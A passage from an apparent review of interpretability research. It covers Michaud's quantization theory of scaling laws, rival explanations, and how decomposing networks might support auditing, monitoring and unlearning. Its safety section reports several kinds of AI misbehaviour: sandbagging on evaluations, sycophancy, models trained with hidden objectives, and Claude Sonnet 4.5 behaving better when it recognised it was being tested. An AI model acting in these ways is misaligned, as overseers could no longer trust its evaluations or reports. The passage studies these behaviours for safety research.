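The quantization model can also be tested without identifying any quanta. In the model, if the exponent for parameters is a, the exponent for data must be a/(1+a), which is always lower. The best-known measurements come from DeepMind's 2022 experiments for its Chinchilla model. The standard formula for these data adds a term that falls with the number of parameters to one that falls with the amount of data. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted this formula and got exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data.

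With a = 0.35, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.26, so halving the data term would take about 15 times as much data. With the fitted exponent, it would take less than 7 times as much.

The mismatch is serious, but the exponents are less certain than they look, because Barkeshli and colleagues found that the standard formula fits the Chinchilla data poorly. When they fitted each model size separately, the data exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, still too high for the quantization model. They had too few measurements to estimate the parameter exponent the same way.

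In their own experiments, the exponents depended heavily on the training setup. Two-layer transformers trained on web text had exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data in one setup, and 0.50 and 0.41 in another. The quantization model predicts data exponents of 0.26 and 0.33, respectively. The first prediction is far below the measured value, but the second is within the spread of the measurements.

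A mismatch could arise because the model treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, so developers can partly make up for a shortage of data with more parameters.

Michaud's 2026 essay includes a joint law for parameters and data. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested it in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) on models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens. Extra data lowered the loss more in larger models, as one would expect if small models lack room for the rarer skills. Under the Chinchilla formula, the reduction should be the same at every model size.

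However, a law that Xu and colleagues designed themselves fitted best. It starts from the same view of skill learning but uses a soft bottleneck between parameters and data. It outperformed both Michaud's law and the Chinchilla formula, and did so again on another team's data. This supports the idea that parameters and data limit each other, but not that skills are discrete, because a network could also run out of room for knowledge it acquires gradually.

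### Other explanations of scaling laws

A power law in the loss can arise without a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks through a graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. At each step, the walk moves to a random neighbour, and the models predict which one. The points have similar numbers of neighbours, so the walk visits them about equally often, and the data contain no power law. The models' loss still fell as a power law in both parameter count and dataset size.

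This is also a task that a model can learn without sudden jumps, because it amounts to estimating a table of probabilities, and such estimates improve gradually with more examples. If the model simply counted how often each step occurred, its excess loss would fall in proportion to 1/D.

Scaling in language may still need another explanation. The parameter exponent was about 1.03 for random walks, roughly two to three times as high as for web text, and it fell as the team made the data more like real language. But a scaling law alone is not evidence for quanta.

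Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the data exponent by how far back in a text a model can look. Tokens that are far apart are only weakly related, and a model needs a lot of data to distinguish a weak relationship from chance. The derivation has three steps:

1. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−u. With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^−1/2. The correlation is larger than the noise up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2u)), so this is how far back the model can usefully look.
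2. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token less uncertain. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^−v.
3. Putting the distance from the first step into the second gives a reducible loss proportional to D^−(v/(2u)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the team measured u = 0.88 and v = 0.325, which predict an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions were consistent with the scaling curves of small transformers, without further adjustment. The theory assumes that models quickly learn to use whatever context is within reach, which was only a few tens of tokens with the team's small datasets. The team doesn't know whether it holds for leading models, which train on trillions of tokens.

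This is a harder test than any the quantization model has passed on language, where the clustering experiment was too imprecise to predict an exponent. Both theories could be true if skills that need more context are also rarer. But if the exponent follows from the statistics of the text, the exponent gives little reason to believe in quanta.

Debowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, also starts from the statistics of text. He derives a scaling law from Zipf's law, the observation that word frequencies follow a power law, by way of how vocabulary and information grow in longer texts. As in Michaud's model, unequal frequencies in the data produce the scaling law, but the derivation does not need discrete skills.

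### The weak quanta hypothesis

In the January 2026 essay, Michaud retreated to a "weak quanta hypothesis" and admitted that no clean experiment could falsify the idea until researchers can decompose networks properly. He and his colleagues had already written in 2023 that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

The hypothesis can fit almost any loss curve. It can explain a sharp drop as the model learning one quantum, and a smooth decline as the model learning many. If a model learns a rare skill before a common one, the common skill may have been harder to learn. These explanations could be correct, but a loss curve can't show whether they are.

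To test the idea, researchers would need to identify the quanta by decomposing the network, rather than inferring them from its loss. They could then check whether each part forms suddenly, whether the most used parts form first, and whether the same parts appear in larger models and in models trained with different random seeds. Testing Michaud's theory therefore depends on solving the review's central problem of how to decompose a network, because a part that forms suddenly under one method of decomposition might form gradually under another.

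Minniti and colleagues have tried to recover quanta on a small scale. They trained a transformer to turn numerals into English number names and looked for candidate quanta in copies of the network saved during training. A simpler model built from these candidates reproduced much of the transformer's behaviour. Researchers can judge whether the candidates make sense because number names follow a few known rules, but they have no comparable list of rules for language as a whole.

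Forecasting new abilities would be harder still, because taking a model apart can reveal only the skills it already has. To predict a new skill, researchers would have to think of it before any model had learned it, and then estimate from the training text how often it would be useful.

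## Can taking a network apart help make it safe?

Developers usually check whether a model is safe by testing it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. Sharkey and colleagues hope that interpretability can catch what these tests miss, such as a model that deliberately underperforms on an evaluation or tells users whatever they already believe. How much researchers need to understand about the network depends on how they want to use the knowledge.

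### How much each use requires

Auditing probably requires the least understanding of the network. An auditor looking for deceptive reasoning can concentrate on the parts that are active on suspicious inputs, and rough descriptions of them may be enough. A latent that is active when the model deceives someone may also be active when it only reads about deception. Researchers find it hard to tell these cases apart, but a method that flags both will still catch the deception. Sharkey and colleagues think such audits are likely feasible with existing methods. They also think auditing suits interpretability well, because most machine learning researchers already work on changing what models do, while hardly anyone outside interpretability studies how models reason.

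Developers could monitor a deployed model in a similar way, much as they moderate content. A more ambitious monitor would flag whenever the model acted for an unusual reason, even if nobody could describe the reason. This would require a decomposition that separates the network into individual mechanisms, but sparse autoencoders identify only active latents.

Removing unwanted knowledge, called unlearning, is harder. Researchers would have to isolate the mechanisms behind, say, knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and remove them without damaging anything else. According to the review, interpretability methods that edit activations had not yet matched other ways of unlearning. It also raises the possibility that pieces of knowledge belong to large, overlapping mechanisms, in which case nobody could remove them one at a time.

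The most demanding use is to show that a model will never do something. If researchers could list all of a network's components, even basic descriptions of them might show that none concerns biological weapons, but missing one component could make that conclusion wrong. Formal verification goes further and proves mathematically that a model's behaviour has some property on every input in a given range. Sharkey and colleagues consider this well beyond what the field can do for large, general models.

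Michaud has co-authored experiments related to several of these uses, all on fairly small networks.

### Removing a cue from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. The classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could get every answer right using gender alone.

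The labels don't show which of the two the classifier should use. The paper compares this to training a model on human feedback, where doing the right thing and winning the overseer's approval may earn the same reward.

The team first looked for the latents that mattered most to the classifier's answers. Switching off each latent in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the latent changes slightly. If a latent has the value 2 and the gradient is 0.3, switching it off should change the output by about 0.6. (The gradient can vary along the way, so they averaged it over ten points between zero and the latent's actual value.)

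This gave a circuit of 67 latents. The researchers read the texts that most activated each latent and judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to the person's profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women. The researchers switched off all 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Answers that match profession | Answers that match gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
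|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Rival method using a list of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 latents switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. After retraining on the original, biased data, the edited classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. The same procedure failed with neurons, because the team could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, the classifier identified the profession correctly only 75.5% of the time.

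This is good evidence that latents can be useful in practice, but the problem was fairly easy. Pythia-70M is tiny, and the researchers had chosen the cue themselves. People can also recognise gender at a glance in a list of texts, but they may not recognise deceptive reasoning as easily. And the autoencoders left 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so an auditor could miss a cue represented in that part.

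### Turning networks into code

Ordinary computer code is easier to verify than a neural network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, therefore built MIPS, a system that trains a small network on a task and translates what it has learned into Python. The networks are recurrent, which means that they read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory, called the hidden state. MIPS works in four steps:

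1. It searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form that computes the same thing.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to read them as bits or whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they could represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It looks for the simplest formulas that describe how these numbers change from one item to the next.

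In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting code adds the two input digits and the previous carry, as children learn to do on paper. The answer digit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. Using a verification tool called Dafny, the team proved that the code correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones they had never tested. But the proof applies to the code, and would cover the network only if the two always gave the same answer.

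MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, which had three attempts at each, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is from early 2024 and shows little about current language models. The benchmark also favoured MIPS, because the team discarded any task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

MIPS failed on some tasks that a programmer would find trivial, such as keeping track of the largest number so far. In some cases the hidden states were so noisy that a few entries in the table of steps were wrong and no simple formula fitted. In others, the network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of whole numbers. Even a correct program could be hard to read. When MIPS skipped the simplification step, its code for adding up the last five numbers was full of arbitrary-looking constants, such as 198 and 483.

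Sharkey and colleagues are uncertain whether the approach can scale to leading models, how much of a real network's computation clean symbolic code could express, and how long that code would be. MIPS's method for reading bits shows part of the difficulty, because to interpret b bits it tries every way of matching 2ᵇ clusters to strings of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A better search might avoid this, but it would not help with a computation that isn't made of bits and whole numbers. For an AI agent, a safety proof would also need a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings, which may be impossible to write down.

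### Keeping one skill and removing the others

A developer might prefer a model that can write code but knows nothing about biological weapons. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied how to make such a model, either by training it only on the skill it needs or by cutting down a general model.

The first is hard because some skills depend on others. The team extended the parity task from Michaud's work on quanta, in which a network must tell whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. They used four simple subtasks, each with its own four bits, and a composite task that used all 16 bits. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion.

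The likely reason is that the parity of 16 bits is the parity of the four smaller parities. A network that already computes those has to combine only four values, whereas one that starts from nothing has to find the right 16 bits among 64. Only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task, and they learned it much more slowly. This fits the explanation, because a second layer can combine what the first has computed.

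The paper calls the task "fairly contrived" and acknowledges that narrow training often works in practice. Self-driving cars, for instance, do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. But if some valuable skills do have this structure, developers may have to train a general model first and then remove what they don't want.

Removing one skill from a network while keeping another is difficult if skills are nonlocal, meaning each is spread over many parts of the network. The team trained networks on two composite tasks, each built from three subtasks of its own, and tried to keep the first skill and remove the second. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the first task, then deleted the neurons that changed it least. In many networks, some of the second skill survived. Brief retraining brought back part of it, although the same amount of training would not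 have been enough to learn it from scratch. The result depended on the network's random starting parameters, and sometimes the two skills separated cleanly.

Training with an extra penalty worked better. If |wᵢ| is the length of the vector of weights belonging to neuron i, the penalty is proportional to

|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …

The penalty applies to each neuron's weights as a group, so it encourages training to set them all to zero together. The team trained the network on the first skill with this penalty and then deleted neurons as before. They could delete more neurons without losing the first skill, and they could not recover the second at any stage.

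Michaud and colleagues also cut down the language model Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. For a given size and amount of training data, removing parts of the model and retraining the rest worked better than training a new model from scratch or by distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate a larger one. But after moderate retraining, removing parts at random worked as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. The advantage therefore seems to have come from starting with a trained model rather than from knowing which parts to keep. The team did not test whether the smaller model had lost its other skills, so this experiment is not evidence of unlearning.

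The parity experiments matter for unlearning because they suggest that a model can fail to show a skill but still contain enough of it for a little training to restore it. Sharkey and colleagues report a similar weakness in training models to refuse harmful requests, which seems to make only shallow changes that are easy to undo. A hierarchy of skills could make the problem worse. If a dangerous skill is a combination of ordinary ones, a model that keeps the ordinary ones might relearn it quickly, but removing them would make the model less useful.

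Both ways of making a narrow model assume that its abilities come from many separate circuits. Michaud and colleagues note that if those abilities come from a single general algorithm instead, it could be hard to make a narrow model as capable as a general one.

### Larger models and rarer mechanisms

More generally, Michaud warned in 2026 that if larger models improve mainly by adding ever rarer mechanisms, interpretability tools will have to grow along with the models and may miss many of the new mechanisms.

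Suppose, in the quantization model, that use frequencies follow the power law with a = 0.5 and that a network grows from 1,000 quanta to 10,000. The 9,000 new quanta together account for only about 1.7% of all use. A tool that found only the original 1,000 would therefore seem to explain the larger network almost completely, even though it missed nine-tenths of the mechanisms.

Michaud hopes that the mechanisms that matter for safety are common enough to find. This seems more plausible for some dangers than others. A model that often considers whether someone is testing it would use the same mechanism in many situations. Knowledge of how to make a particular toxin might be useful on very few pages of the training text but still be dangerous if a user ever asks for it. If Michaud is right about scale, auditing for common patterns of reasoning could keep working on large models, but listing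 all of a model's mechanisms would become harder.

Automation could reduce the work required. Marks and colleagues adapted the clustering method from the quantization paper to sort Pythia-70M's predictions into thousands of groups and automatically compute a circuit for each, but people still had to interpret the circuits. In two groups that each seemed to represent a single skill, the researchers found several mechanisms. For instance, the model had two separate ways to predict the word "to". Sharkey and colleagues do not expect fully automating current methods to produce satisfactory explanations.

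### Comparisons with simpler methods

Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability research has produced few tools that make leading AI systems safer in the real world. Developers still generally train, evaluate, monitor and debug these systems without understanding how they work inside. The review cites critics who complain that researchers often test their methods without comparing them to simpler ones, and it calls for such comparisons in every application to safety. It doesn't require interpretability methods to win every comparison, since one that performs about as well as a simpler method might have other advantages or improve later.

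Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes two of the review's authors, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, published one such comparison in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, but probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder latents did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

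This is consistent with the experiment with professors and nurses. DeepMind's team had labelled examples of what they were looking for, which a probe needs. A probe trained on the labels in the other experiment could not have separated profession from gender. Latents may therefore be most useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, or have no examples that isolate it. Many of the possible auditing uses that the review describes involve such cases.

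Anthropic tested this in a 2025 study whose first author, Samuel Marks, had also led the work on sparse feature circuits. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. However, the other three teams could also search the training data, so the study does not show how much of their success was due to interpretability.

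Later that year, Anthropic used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour harder to trust. When researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. They did this by finding and changing a few directions, without needing a complete decomposition of the model.

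### Regulation

AI rules could also use interpretability, although Sharkey and colleagues found that existing governance efforts rarely specify how. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Interpretability tools might help evaluators draw out dangerous abilities that a model does not readily show, or help investigators work out which part of an input led to an incident. They might also help people exercise their right under EU data protection law to an explanation of certain automated decisions. More speculatively, governments could use these tools to check whether companies or other countries are complying with the rules.

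But people can also use the field's progress to argue against regulation. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false and cite it as an example of lobbying that relied on the field's modest progress.
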